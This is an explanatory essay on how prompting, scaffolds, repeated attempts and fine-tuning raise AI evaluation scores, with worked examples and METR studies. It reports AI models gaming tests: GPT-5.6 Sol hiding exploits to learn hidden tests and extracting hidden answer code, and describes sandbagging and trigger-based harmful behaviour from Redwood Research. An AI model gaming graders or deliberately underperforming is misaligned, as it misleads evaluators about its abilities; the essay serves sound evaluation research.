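# Elicitation in AI capability evaluations: gains from prompting, scaffolding, repeated attempts and fine-tuning

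## Models, harnesses and what a capability score reports

Elicitation is the work of getting a trained AI model to perform as well as it can on a task. Evaluators need it because a model's test score can rise with a better prompt, a web browser, a second attempt or some extra training, and people often find such improvements only months after the model's release. Developers and governments use test scores to judge whether a model could help someone attack a computer network or build a weapon. If the score is far below what a capable user could get out of the model, the model looks safer than it is.

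### From weights to an agent

Most of these tests evaluate large language models, which are programs that take in text and produce text. A model is mainly a very long list of numbers, called weights. It predicts the next token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) by doing arithmetic on the input and the weights.

Developers set the weights in two stages. In pre-training, they run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust the weights a little at a time to improve its predictions of the next token. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it follows instructions unreliably. In post-training, developers adjust the same weights using demonstrations of good answers, people's ratings of answers and, for models that have to take actions, scored practice. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, explains in its glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth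 Getting Right* (2026) that during this practice a training program runs the model through many episodes of a task, scores each one and uses the scores to update the weights.

After that the weights stay fixed unless someone trains the model again. Who can do that depends on how the model was released. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British security think tank RUSI, explains that anyone can download an open-weight model and then run, fine-tune or inspect it. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's chat product or programming interface. A post-training enhancement is any technique that improves a trained model's performance without repeating its pre-training. It need not involve training, so a better prompt counts.

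On its own, a model answers one prompt and stops. It has no memory between calls. It can write a request to run a command, but other software has to run the command. The model and that software together make up an agent.

### One task, step by step

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives the example of an agent that has to fix a flaw in a login system that occurs when the password field is empty. A run on a task like this goes roughly as follows.

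1. The software around the model puts together the first prompt. It holds some general instructions, the task, and descriptions of the available tools (reading files, editing files, running tests).
2. The model writes some text. Part of it is a request in a fixed format, say to open a file in the folder with the login code.
3. The software picks the request out of the text. If the format is wrong, it may send back an error message, ask again or end the run. Otherwise it carries out the command and adds the output to the next prompt.
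4. The model reads the longer prompt and makes its next request. A model can take in only so much text at once, so on a long task the software also has to cut or summarise what came earlier.
5. The loop ends when the model submits its work, or when the run hits a limit on tokens, time or steps.
6. A grader checks the result. In this case two automatic tests try an empty password and a missing one, and the task counts as solved if the repaired system rejects both.

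The model supplies the text in steps 2 and 4. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts every other choice in the loop, from building the prompt to deciding when to stop, as part of the harness.

Sources disagree about what "harness" means. Anthropic separates the "evaluation harness", which runs and grades the tests, from the "agent harness" or scaffold, which lets the model act. Hugging Face uses "scaffolding" for the instructions, tool descriptions and format that the model works from, and "harness" for the program that runs the loop. It also notes that in many products "harness" means everything except the model. In this broad sense, which is convenient for interpreting scores, the harness is everything around the model during a test: prompt, tools, agent program, budget and stopping rule. The scaffold is the agent program inside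 the harness, which determines what the model sees and what happens with its output.

The same model may well take a different action at every step if it runs in a different scaffold. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, ran most models in a plain scaffold, Modular, where the model writes one command, the scaffold executes it and returns the output, and the cycle repeats. For OpenAI's o1, which seemed to struggle with tools in their setup, they used another scaffold, Triframe. There the model drafts a plan, then proposes three commands using the plan and three without it. It rates each of the six twice on a scale from −2 to 2, and the scaffold executes the command with the highest average rating.

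The grader can distort a score too. Anthropic found that some tasks in Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, required a script without specifying where to save it, but the tests checked only one location. An agent could fail by saving a correct script somewhere else.

### The score as a function

Zhang and colleagues write a benchmark score as $B(M,H)$, the joint result of a model $M$ and a harness $H$. It helps to give two parts of the test conditions their own letters, because evaluators often change them and leave everything else alone. One is the token budget $T$, the amount of text the model may read and write on a task before the run ends. The other is the number of attempts $k$. For a test with $N$ tasks the score is then

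$$S(M,H,T,k)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Pr(\text{at least one of } k \text{ attempts at task } i \text{ succeeds}).$$

The probability inside the sum is called pass@k. Suppose an agent has a 75% chance of succeeding at a task on each attempt, and its attempts are independent. With three attempts, the chance of at least one success is $1-0.25^3$, or about 98%. If the user needs all three to succeed, the chance is $0.75^3$, or about 42%. When only "the score" is reported, readers can't tell which of these figures it is.

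The harness affects the score in the same way. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software-engineering tasks, Zhang and colleagues report from a public leaderboard that Claude Opus 4.5 reached 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Anthropic's product, Claude Code. Both are valid values of the same function at different settings of $H$, so a table that lists only the model's name could include either.

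### Elicitation, uplift and gap

Elicitation techniques fall into four broad groups. Prompting changes the words the model receives, for instance by telling it to break a problem into parts first. Scaffolding adds a program that organises the model's work over many steps, and tools such as a command line or a browser let it act. Repeated attempts let the model try the same task several times and keep the best result. Fine-tuning trains the model a little further on chosen examples, which changes its weights.

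Two quantities describe what this work achieves and what it leaves undone. Elicitation uplift is the rise in a model's score from a stated enhancement, measured against a stated baseline. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score an evaluator measured and the score a stated actor could reach with stated effort. If $S^*(a,e)$ is the score that actor $a$ could reach with effort $e$, then

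$$G(a,e)=S^*(a,e)-S_{\text{measured}}.$$

A capability score depends on the harness as well as the model. In an invented example, a model solves 30 of 100 tasks at release. The evaluator improves the harness, and the model solves 45. Six months later, another team works on the same model and gets it to 60.

| Stage | Tasks solved | Uplift over the release score | Gap to the other team's score |
|---|---|---|---|
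| At release | 30 | – | 30 |
| After the evaluator's work | 45 | 15 | 15 |
| After the other team's work | 60 | 30 | 0 |

The evaluator raised the score from 30% to 45%, an uplift of 15 percentage points, which narrowed the gap at release from 30 points to 15. The same uplift can also be reported as a 50% increase, so it's important to check the unit before comparing two papers.

The evaluator can compute the uplift from two scores it already has. At release, it can only guess the gap, which depends on the score someone else will get from the model. The zero in the last row does not mean that the model could not score higher, because a third team might reach 70.

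The gap also depends on which user is the concern. Suppose a lone user with a free weekend could get the model to solve 40 tasks. Measured against that user, the gap was 10 points at release and is −5 after the evaluator's work, so the evaluator's score now overstates what this person could do. A statement like "the elicitation gap is 15 points" therefore needs to specify an actor and an amount of effort. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that malicious actors differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a set of commitments for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, requires signatories to at least match the elicitation abilities of the misusers relevant to each risk scenario, and to match the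 tools and scaffolding of the model's expected use. The testing organisation METR (2024) describes the effort more loosely in its elicitation guidelines, as "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement".

Evaluators need to take the same care with the baseline when they report uplift. If the evaluator had started from a bare prompt with no tools, under which the model solved 10 tasks, the same final score of 45 would have given an uplift of 35 points.

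"Uplift" has another common meaning in AI safety. In studies of misuse, it usually means how much better people perform a task with an AI model than without it, which researchers measure by comparing a group that has the model with a group that doesn't. Elicitation uplift is the difference in one model's performance between two setups. A model could gain 15 points from a better harness and still be of little help to an expert who already knows how to do the task.

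### Development tasks, test tasks and sampling error

If the evaluator in the example had spent weeks adjusting the harness while watching results on the same 100 tasks, some of the 15 points might come from tricks that work only on those tasks. To guard against this, evaluators usually try out prompts and scaffolds on a development set, or "dev set", then freeze the harness and take the score from a separate test set.

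According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first choose a scaffold on a small development set and make tweaks to remove spurious failures, meaning those that are easy to fix and have little to do with the model's ability. They then launch six independent runs on each task in a larger test set, about 1,000 runs in all. Afterwards they check whether the model's token budget was large enough and whether any scores came from cheating.

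Even a clean test set is only a sample of the possible tasks, so evaluators report a confidence interval to show the uncertainty in a score. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about 21% to 39% for 30 successes in 100 tasks, and about 35% to 55% for 45 successes. These intervals overlap, but the improvement may be real because both scores come from the same tasks. If the better harness solved the original 30 tasks and 15 more, the 95% interval for the improvement is about 8 to 22 percentage points. If the scores came from two separate sets of 100 tasks, it would be about 2 to 28 points.

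Agent tests often include several attempts at each task, and the method for calculating confidence intervals has to account for this. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing and file reading, with three attempts per question. It used a bootstrap, which draws questions at random from the test, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the accuracy. It repeats this 5,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each time a question is drawn, all its attempts are included, because three attempts at one question provide less information than one attempt at each of three questions. To estimate differences between scaffolds, the bootstrap uses the same drawn questions for every scaffold.

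The interval around the evaluator's score of 45 doesn't account for the elicitation gap. Its upper end is near 55, but the other team later got the same model to 60. More test tasks would have narrowed the interval and moved its upper end further below 60.

### Time horizons

A percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the tasks are. Kwa and colleagues, who work at METR, therefore put scores on a scale of human working time. The time horizon of a model is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Their tasks take people anywhere from 1 second to 30 hours. Among them are picking out a shell script from four file names (3 seconds), writing a data-conversion script (56 minutes) and speeding up a trading simulator with custom graphics-processor code (8 hours). They timed people on most of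 the tasks, ran each agent about eight times per task, and fitted the curve

$$p_{\text{success}}=\sigma\big((\log h-\log t)\cdot\beta\big),$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The fit yields $h$ and $\beta$ for each agent. When $t$ equals $h$ the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is exactly one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ describes how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. It falls off slowly: horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than those at 50%.

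A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human expert, not how long the model works; agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so the model doesn't have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task set.

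A time horizon depends on the scaffold, token limit and tuning used, as any other agent score does, although measuring it in human time can make it look like a property of the model alone. According to Starace, the time-horizon paper's team spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of its models and did lighter work on the others. The paper therefore treats its horizons as reasonable lower bounds.

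## When an enhancement reveals an ability and when it supplies one

If a change to the harness raises a model's score, the rise counts as uplift however the change produced it. Suppose a model works out the right answers to 15 problems but gets no marks because it writes them in the wrong format. A prompt that specifies the format raises the score by revealing an ability the model already had. Pasting the 15 answers into the prompt would raise the score by the same amount, but the prompt would be supplying the answers and the model would only have to copy them.

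Most enhancements fall between revealing an ability and supplying one, and one way to place them is to ask where the hard part of the solution came from. By this test, an enhancement reveals an ability if the knowledge and steps that make the task difficult came from the model's original weights, and supplies it if they came from the prompt, a tool or new training examples. Nobody can read a model's abilities directly from its weights, so evaluators have to infer the source from how the enhancement behaves.

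### Four tests and their counterexamples

Four properties of an enhancement are evidence that it revealed an ability:

- It carries little information about the task.
- It also works on tasks that its designers had not seen.
- If it involves training, a few examples are enough.
- The same enhancement does not help a weaker model.

The information test assumes that an enhancement can't supply what it doesn't contain. "Check your work before answering" contains no algebra, so if adding it to a prompt raises algebra scores, the algebra came from the model. But a web browser contains nothing about any particular task, and it can still lead an agent to a page with the worked solution. The length of a hint is also a poor guide, since "use induction on the edges" may contain the one idea that a model could not find for a proof. The test can also wrongly count an enhancement as supplying an ability.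 In the Terminal-Bench tasks that checked for a script in one unstated location, adding that location to the prompt would give the model task-specific information without helping it write the script.

Success on unseen tasks suggests that the enhancement isn't just a store of answers, but it doesn't show that the model itself has the ability. A model could pass along a chess engine's good moves in positions nobody has ever seen without having learned chess. Failure on unseen tasks is also ambiguous. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes a developer who has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. If one of the test tasks involves collusion, the model might have the ability all along but deliberately underperform on that task alone, which researchers call sandbagging. Training on the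 first five tasks might not prevent this.

The number of training examples matters because broad knowledge takes a lot of data to learn. If ten examples are enough to make a model translate Finnish, it almost certainly learned Finnish in pre-training. But training can also create a simple skill that the model didn't have before, and this should take few examples. Redwood Research thinks even GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, could probably learn to behave harmfully whenever the date "2024" appears in its prompt. A need for many examples doesn't prove that the training supplied the skill, either. Training on demonstrations may be inefficient, and a model may do worse by imitating people than by using strategies that suit it better.

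Comparing with a weaker model can catch enhancements that contain the solution, because a solution should help almost any model that can copy it. But some help takes skill to use. A technical manual might raise only the stronger model's score, because the weaker one can't follow it, even though the manual supplied the knowledge to both. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), that complex scaffolds with many tools can produce larger gains on more capable models. The comparison can also mislead in the opposite direction, when a large gain for a weaker model suggests that the enhancement supplied a solution the model actually produced itself. In a case the paper cites, the small model Qwen3-4B performed on par with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini by using recursive self-aggregation,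 in which a model repeatedly combines its own draft answers.

### A solution outline and a chess engine

The tests are more useful when an evaluator applies them to parts of a task. Suppose an agent has to speed up a slow program, and the prompt outlines the solution: find the function that rereads a file on every call, store its contents in memory, and update the stored copy when the file changes. This outline is full of task-specific information and would be useless for most other slow programs. It supplies the diagnosis and the plan, but the agent still has to write the code, so a working program is evidence that the model can implement the plan.

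An evaluator can find out which part was missing by adding the hints one at a time and measuring the success rate after each, rather than only with all of them. If the model succeeds in 10% of runs without help, 15% when the prompt names the function and 80% when it also describes the fix, its main difficulty was devising the fix. If a weaker model succeeds in only 5% of runs with the full outline, carrying out the plan also takes some skill.

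In the chess case, suppose the harness sends each position to a specialist engine and asks the model to submit the engine's move. The agent may then beat every human player. A weaker model that can relay moves will play just as well, which shows that the skill comes from the engine. But if the weaker model garbles the notation, it will lose, and the stronger model will seem to know chess. A better control is to replace the model with a short script that forwards positions and moves. The script would play as well as the agent, so the model contributed almost nothing to the quality of play.

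The case is less clear if the evaluator provides only a command line and the model finds, installs and runs the engine on its own initiative. The engine still supplies the chess ability, but the model has shown that it can recognise what it lacks and obtain a suitable tool, which a forwarding script couldn't do.

### Ten examples, a hundred thousand examples and ten thousand guesses

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so an ability that appears after training belongs to the fine-tuned model, but the original model may or may not have had it. If each training example is 500 tokens long, ten examples contain 5,000 tokens, about the length of a long article, and a hundred thousand contain 50 million. Suppose a model's success at predicting unfamiliar chemical reactions rises from 5% to 60% after ten examples. The examples can't have taught it all the chemistry involved, and more likely showed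 it what kind of answer to give. A hundred thousand examples could contain a whole course in the subject, so the same rise could come from new knowledge.

A large training set does not prove that fine-tuning taught the model the ability, because most of the examples may have been unnecessary. The evaluator can train separate copies of the model on 10, 100, 1,000 and more examples and compare their scores on unseen tasks. A score that jumps at 10 examples and then levels off suggests that the ability already existed. A steady rise over the whole range is more consistent with new learning, though inefficient training could also produce it. Redwood Research describes a trade-off in choosing the training tasks. If they closely resemble the test tasks, fine-tuning may teach the skill under test. Making them less similar reduces that risk, but a model could then sandbag only on the test tasks.

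Ten thousand guesses filtered by a checker raise the same question without any training. The resulting score is pass@k with $k=10{,}000$, and it can be perfect even if the model contributes nothing. When the task is to find a four-digit code, a script that tries every code from 0000 to 9999 always succeeds. Information theory gives a limit on how much the checker can contribute: picking one of $k$ candidates supplies at most $\log_2 k$ bits of information. For 10,000 guesses this is

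$$\log_2 10{,}000\approx 13.3\text{ bits},$$

which is exactly enough to identify a four-digit code.

Now suppose the answer is a random ten-letter key to a cipher, and the model has an encrypted message to work from. There are $26^{10}$ possible keys, about 141 trillion, so identifying the right one takes about 47 bits. Ten thousand random guesses have roughly a 1 in 14 billion chance of including it. If the agent regularly finds such keys within 10,000 guesses, the checker supplied at most 13.3 bits, and the other 34 or so came from the model's analysis of the message. A fair baseline for repeated guessing is therefore a random guesser with the same number of attempts and the same checker.

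The checker that picks out a correct answer from many attempts is part of the enhancement. A would-be codebreaker can do the checker's job in real use, because they can tell when a message becomes readable. Someone who asks for a medical diagnosis can't check the answers this way, so a correct one among 10,000 wrong ones doesn't help them.

### When the model cheats

An agent can also pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the test. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its time-horizon tasks using its ReAct harness, a simple loop in which the model reasons, acts and reads the result. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on that harness. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to obtain information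 about a task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for such runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide how to score them. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on that decision.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
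|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The same runs can produce very different time horizons depending on how the evaluator scores cheating. In an invented example, an agent makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person eight hours. It solves four legitimately, fails two, and passes the other four by cheating. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the evaluator discards those runs (four out of six), and 80% if cheating counts as success. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, the middle of the range that Kwa and colleagues found, these success rates correspond to 50% horizons of about 5, 18 and 40 hours, so doubling the success rate multiplies the horizon by eight. In a real fit, the slope of the curve also changes,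 which can push the estimates further apart.

Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model would not have solved the task honestly. If the model took a shortcut on a task well within its ability, the score understates that ability, much as a spurious failure would. Any cheating that reviewers miss still counts as success.

Discarding the cheating runs assumes that, among tasks of similar length, the model cheats no more often on those it can't solve than on those it can. If it mostly cheats when it is stuck, discarding removes runs that would have failed and makes the estimated horizon too long. Discarding also left METR with no runs for several informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

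A customer who needs working software would not count it as success when a model gets past the grader by cheating. The flaw in the test environment supplied the answer, much as the engine supplied the chess moves. But the exploit is evidence of a different ability, finding and using security flaws, and an evaluator worried about AI systems that break out of their restrictions would want to record it separately.

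The choice also changes how the model compares with other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, a news report, puts the 11.3-hour result roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. At over 270 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be far ahead of both. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and it trusts its tasks only up to 16 hours, well below the two larger figures.

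METR still concluded, from the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had provided, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions. Independent evidence would have to come from new runs. METR believes the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so evaluators could state the rules more clearly, fix the flaws and run the same tasks again. If the model then succeeded without cheating where it had cheated before, that would show that 11.3 hours was too low.

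### Inference, systems and asset gain

Goemans and colleagues instead sort enhancements by what someone needs to produce them. They define "non-model gains" as capability improvements that do not come from pre-training or standard post-training, and divide them into three kinds.

Inference gain comes from using more computation while the model runs, through longer reasoning or more parallel attempts. It usually reveals ability, because the model writes the extra text, though a checker can add information when it selects among attempts. The gain depends on earlier training. Extra computation did little for older models, but reinforcement learning, which is scored practice during post-training, has made newer models better at using it. Goemans and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to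 2.5 times as many tokens.

Taking computation away can also show this effect. The forum post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a 50% time horizon of probably 15 to 40 minutes without a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model normally writes before it answers. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all of the tasks. The task set also differed from METR's, so subtracting this horizon from METR's would not give the gain from reasoning.

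Systems gain comes from what people build around a model or add to it for a narrow purpose, such as tools, elaborate prompts, scaffolds with several agents, and fine-tuning. The category includes both the prompt that fixes an answer's format and the harness with a chess engine, so an evaluator can't tell from the category alone whether the model already had the ability. Goemans and colleagues think that most products built on these models do not advance what AI can do. Their main example of one that did is Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with tools including a code browser and a debugger. It was the first agent based on a language model to discover a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The tools let the model inspect the code and watch it run, but didn't locate the flaw for it.

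Asset gain comes from resources that the model's developers and testers do not have, such as classified data, government expertise or specialised hardware. These resources often clearly supply an ability. An agent with a government's secret list of software flaws can break into systems it otherwise could not, without having to find the flaws itself. Hardware is less clear-cut, since a better laboratory instrument might let a model apply knowledge it already had. Outsiders can hardly estimate these gains because they cannot test with the assets.

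A system can combine several kinds of gain. In the paper's example of a cyber agent, the scaffold helps the model detect vulnerabilities, and extra computation lets it scan more databases and try more exploits. Goemans and colleagues also expect future gains from putting models in robots, models that continue to learn after release, and many AI systems interacting.

### What someone could do with the model

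The difference between revealing an ability and supplying one matters when people credit a model with that ability. A developer that advertises a model's chess skill is misleading its customers if an engine chooses the moves, and a researcher explaining a jump in scores needs to know how much came from the model and how much from the harness. The difference matters much less to someone whose network is under attack. If an intruder uses a model and a specialist program to break in, the damage is the same whether the model or the program found the flaw.

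For safety purposes, Goemans and colleagues therefore favour asking what an actor with given resources could elicit over a given period, rather than what the model's absolute limit is. Their three categories help answer that question because each corresponds to a different barrier. Inference gain costs money for computing. A scaffold takes expertise to build, but others can copy it freely once its design is known. Asset gain depends on restricted assets that only a few organisations hold.

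Goemans and colleagues raise the objection that the underlying model still limits what any harness can achieve, and that many of the best-known systems gains used models at or near the frontier. They accept that the model remains important, but reply that as widely available models improve, more people can use a harness to reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the most capable systems still need the best models. This reply is convincing for risks that depend on how many people could cause harm, but less so for an attack that only the most capable system could carry out.

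The source of an ability still matters somewhat to misuse. If a specialist program could do the whole job alone, as the chess engine can, withholding the model would not prevent the harm. Testing the combined system shows what an actor could do with both, but to find out what the model's release adds, an evaluator has to compare the actor's options with and without the model.

Redwood Research distinguishes this kind of elicitation, which estimates what a person could achieve with a model, from elicitation that estimates what the model might do by itself once in use. For the first kind, a developer can have testers stand in for the attackers and compare the two groups' labour and skills. A hundred full-time contractors, for instance, probably outnumber the likely pool of lone terrorists and have more skill. The testers may teach the model new skills or attach any tool the attackers could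 get, because the attackers could do the same.

The distinction matters again when the worry is that a model might misbehave without anyone's help. An AI company may want to know whether its model can already recognise a certain signal and evade safety checks when it appears. If the company trains the model directly on that task and the model succeeds, the training may have taught it the skill, just as the same training could probably teach GPT-2. The result would then overstate the danger from the model the company plans to release, which never had that training.

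## Gains from prompts, tools and agent scaffolds

Anyone who can send text to a model can rewrite its prompt, connect it to tools or build a scaffold around it, even if the model is closed.

### Why each change can help

Worked examples in the prompt show the model what a correct answer looks like. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such examples on three classification datasets with the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. The model averaged 27.4% with no examples and 40.8% with all the available ones. The largest gain, from 7% to 29%, came on a task that required picking the criminal charge for a case from 215 options. On a chemistry task the score rose only from 12% to 15%, perhaps because examples convey the wording of the labels more easily than they convey chemistry. Extra examples can also lower scores, as happened on seven of nine other datasets when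 the model went from 32 examples to all of them.

Written reasoning helps because a model does a limited amount of computation for each token. A model asked for 47 × 68 with no working has to produce the first digit of the answer almost at once. If it first writes 47 × 60 = 2,820 and 47 × 8 = 376, it can read both results back and only has to add them. Developers now train many models to reason this way by default, so an instruction to think step by step adds less than it once did.

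Prompts can also include facts about the test. An agent that doesn't know its token budget can't sensibly decide whether to check its work again or submit it. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which describes how the research group runs a benchmark of 500 real software problems, uses a prompt that includes the budget and an instruction not to modify the tests. Without that instruction, the model might repair the fault but also rename a function, and the repair would then fail the original tests. It can also be worth mentioning that there is no user. METR noticed that GPT-5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, ended many test runs by offering more help to a user who didn't exist.

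A tool's design affects how much it helps. When Anthropic built a scaffold for an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, it found that models got file paths wrong after moving to another folder, so it made the editing tool accept only full paths. To edit a file, the model supplies the old text and its replacement, and the tool makes the change only if the old text occurs exactly once in the file. Otherwise, the tool returns an error message and the model can try again.

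Small improvements in error recovery add up over a long task. In a 30-step task, suppose each step has a 2% chance of a mistake that ruins the run unless the agent corrects it. If mistakes are independent and the agent corrects none of them, it finishes with probability $0.98^{30}$, or about 55%. If clear error messages let it correct nine mistakes in ten, the probability rises to $0.998^{30}$, or about 94%, even though the model makes mistakes just as often at each step.

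On long runs, how the scaffold cuts earlier text also matters. The scaffold in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) deletes the oldest messages, except the instructions, when the context window fills up. This keeps the run going, but the agent may forget an early result and repeat the work. Adding more text doesn't necessarily help. The best classification harness that Lee and colleagues found scored 48.6% with about 11,400 tokens of added context, while a leading hand-designed method scored 40.9% with 50,800.

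### Three scaffolds on one task

Suppose a file lists a shop's orders, with a date, an amount and a status for each. An agent has to report the shop's income for March and can submit only one answer. One order, for 1,250, is marked "refunded" in the status column. The correct answer is 17,150.

The simplest of the three scaffolds is ReAct, short for "reason and act". Each round of this loop consists of a thought, an action and the action's result, called an observation. As *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) describes it, the cycle repeats until the model chooses a finishing action or reaches a limit on the number of rounds. On the shop's file, a run might go like this:

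1. The model writes that it needs to know the file's layout and prints the first five lines. All five orders have the status "paid".
2. It writes a short program to add up the March amounts. The program crashes because one amount contains a comma.
3. It reads the error message, removes the commas and gets 18,400.
4. It submits 18,400, which is wrong because the total includes the refunded order.

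According to the original paper, *ReAct* (2022), a thought doesn't affect the outside environment, so it produces no observation. It can only help by changing the text from which the model chooses its next action. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) questioned whether the thoughts made the method work. It traced the gains on a simulated household game to worked examples that closely resembled the test problems, and found that replacing words with synonyms could worsen the results. That criticism applies to the early prompts, which relied on such examples. The loop itself can still help, since the agent in the shop task could not have fixed its program without seeing the error.

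Triframe, the METR scaffold that compares six proposed commands before each action, might catch the mistake. After the agent gets 18,400, the advisor (the model call that drafts a plan) might suggest checking that customers had paid for every order. Five actors might then propose submitting 18,400, while the sixth might propose listing the values in the status column. If the raters give the sixth proposal the highest average score, the agent runs that command, sees the word "refunded", and can correct the total in the next round.

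The gain comes from having more chances to propose the right step. If each proposal has a 20% chance of including the check and the proposals are independent, at least one of six includes it with probability $1-0.8^6$, or about 74%. That proposal must still be rated above the others, and the same model does the rating, so the ratings may reflect the same blind spot. Triframe also uses far more computation per action than ReAct, so part of its gain may come from the extra computation rather than the arrangement of roles.

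In a planner-then-executor scaffold, one call to the model writes the whole plan at the start. For the shop, the plan might be to read the column names, look for cancelled or refunded orders, add up the remaining March amounts and submit the total. An executor then carries out the plan, often with access to only the current step and the results so far. It has less text to read and is less likely to stray from the goal. The weakness is that the planner writes the plan before seeing the file. If the plan leaves out the check for refunds, an executor told only to add the amounts will produce 18,400. Designers can reduce this risk by having the executor report anything unexpected and letting the planner revise the plan.

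Agents can also get stuck following a plan they are free to change. In one METR run, Claude Opus 4.5 worked in Anthropic's Claude Code, which prompts the model to keep to-do lists on long tasks. It made a four-step plan and found only at the fourth step that its solution was poor, but submitted it anyway. METR suggests the model may have a strong drive to tick items off and an aversion to unticking them. The best scaffold may differ between models. In METR's preliminary measurements, GPT-5 did better with Triframe and Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct.

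### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In March 2024, METR published an early attempt to measure how much elicitation adds to performance. It tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks in 12 families. The tasks included programming puzzles, repairing faulty servers, two easy hacking exercises, a small machine-learning experiment, science questions and rough numerical estimates. METR ran each task three times in families with fewer than ten tasks, but question answering and reasoning still made up about 61% of the total weight. Each agent had 500,000 tokens per task, at least ten times what an efficient solution should need, and performance had levelled off by that limit.

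METR first varied the model while keeping a basic scaffold, which gave the model a short prompt and let it run Bash commands and Python programs. GPT-4 straight from pre-training succeeded on 5% of the tasks, with a demonstration of agent behaviour added to its prompt. The June 2023 release, which had been through OpenAI's post-training, succeeded on 30%. METR gives the gain as 26 points, presumably from unrounded scores.

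METR then kept the June 2023 model and improved the scaffold in three stages. The first used OpenAI's chat format and built-in tool calling. The second added tools for structured reasoning, file editing, web browsing and vision, and made the agent more robust. In the third, the agent generated eight possible actions at every step, and a reward model chose among them. The reward model was a copy of GPT-4 that METR had fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

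| GPT-4 version | Scaffold | Success rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | Basic, with a demonstration | 5% ± 2 |
| June 2023 release | Basic | 30% ± 6 |
| June 2023 release | All tools and reward model | 38% ± 6 |

METR's own work therefore added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. If the last two results were independent, the 95% interval for the gain would run from about −0.5 to 16.5 points. This interval is only a rough guide because the agents attempted the same tasks, but it shows that the result is consistent with both no gain and a gain twice as large as METR observed. The 8 points also combine the effects of several elicitation methods, since the reward model involved fine-tuning and roughly doubled the tokens used for each step.

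More elaborate software could also reduce performance. METR tried the same model in two off-the-shelf agents, an August 2023 version of AutoGPT and a ReAct agent built with the popular toolkit LangChain. Both did noticeably worse than the basic scaffold. The LangChain agent had performed very poorly until METR added code to shorten long outputs and stop commands that ran for too long. An evaluator who had tested only these two agents would have underestimated GPT-4.

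METR lists reasons its estimates might be too high. It picked tasks that seemed about the right difficulty for these agents, and kept some task families only after seeing an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo succeed at least once, which could exaggerate the differences between agents. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the pre-trained model. With more work on prompts, that model might have scored above 5%, and the gain from post-training would have looked smaller.

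METR's results may also understate the gains from post-training. OpenAI had probably already trained GPT-4 on skills like those in the test, so there might be more room for easy improvement on dangerous tasks. METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's API, and it left out obvious techniques such as training the agent on human demonstrations. It also found that post-training improved performance about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. But METR had tuned its scaffolds mainly for GPT-4, which may have exaggerated the difference between the two models and made the post-training gains look smaller by comparison.

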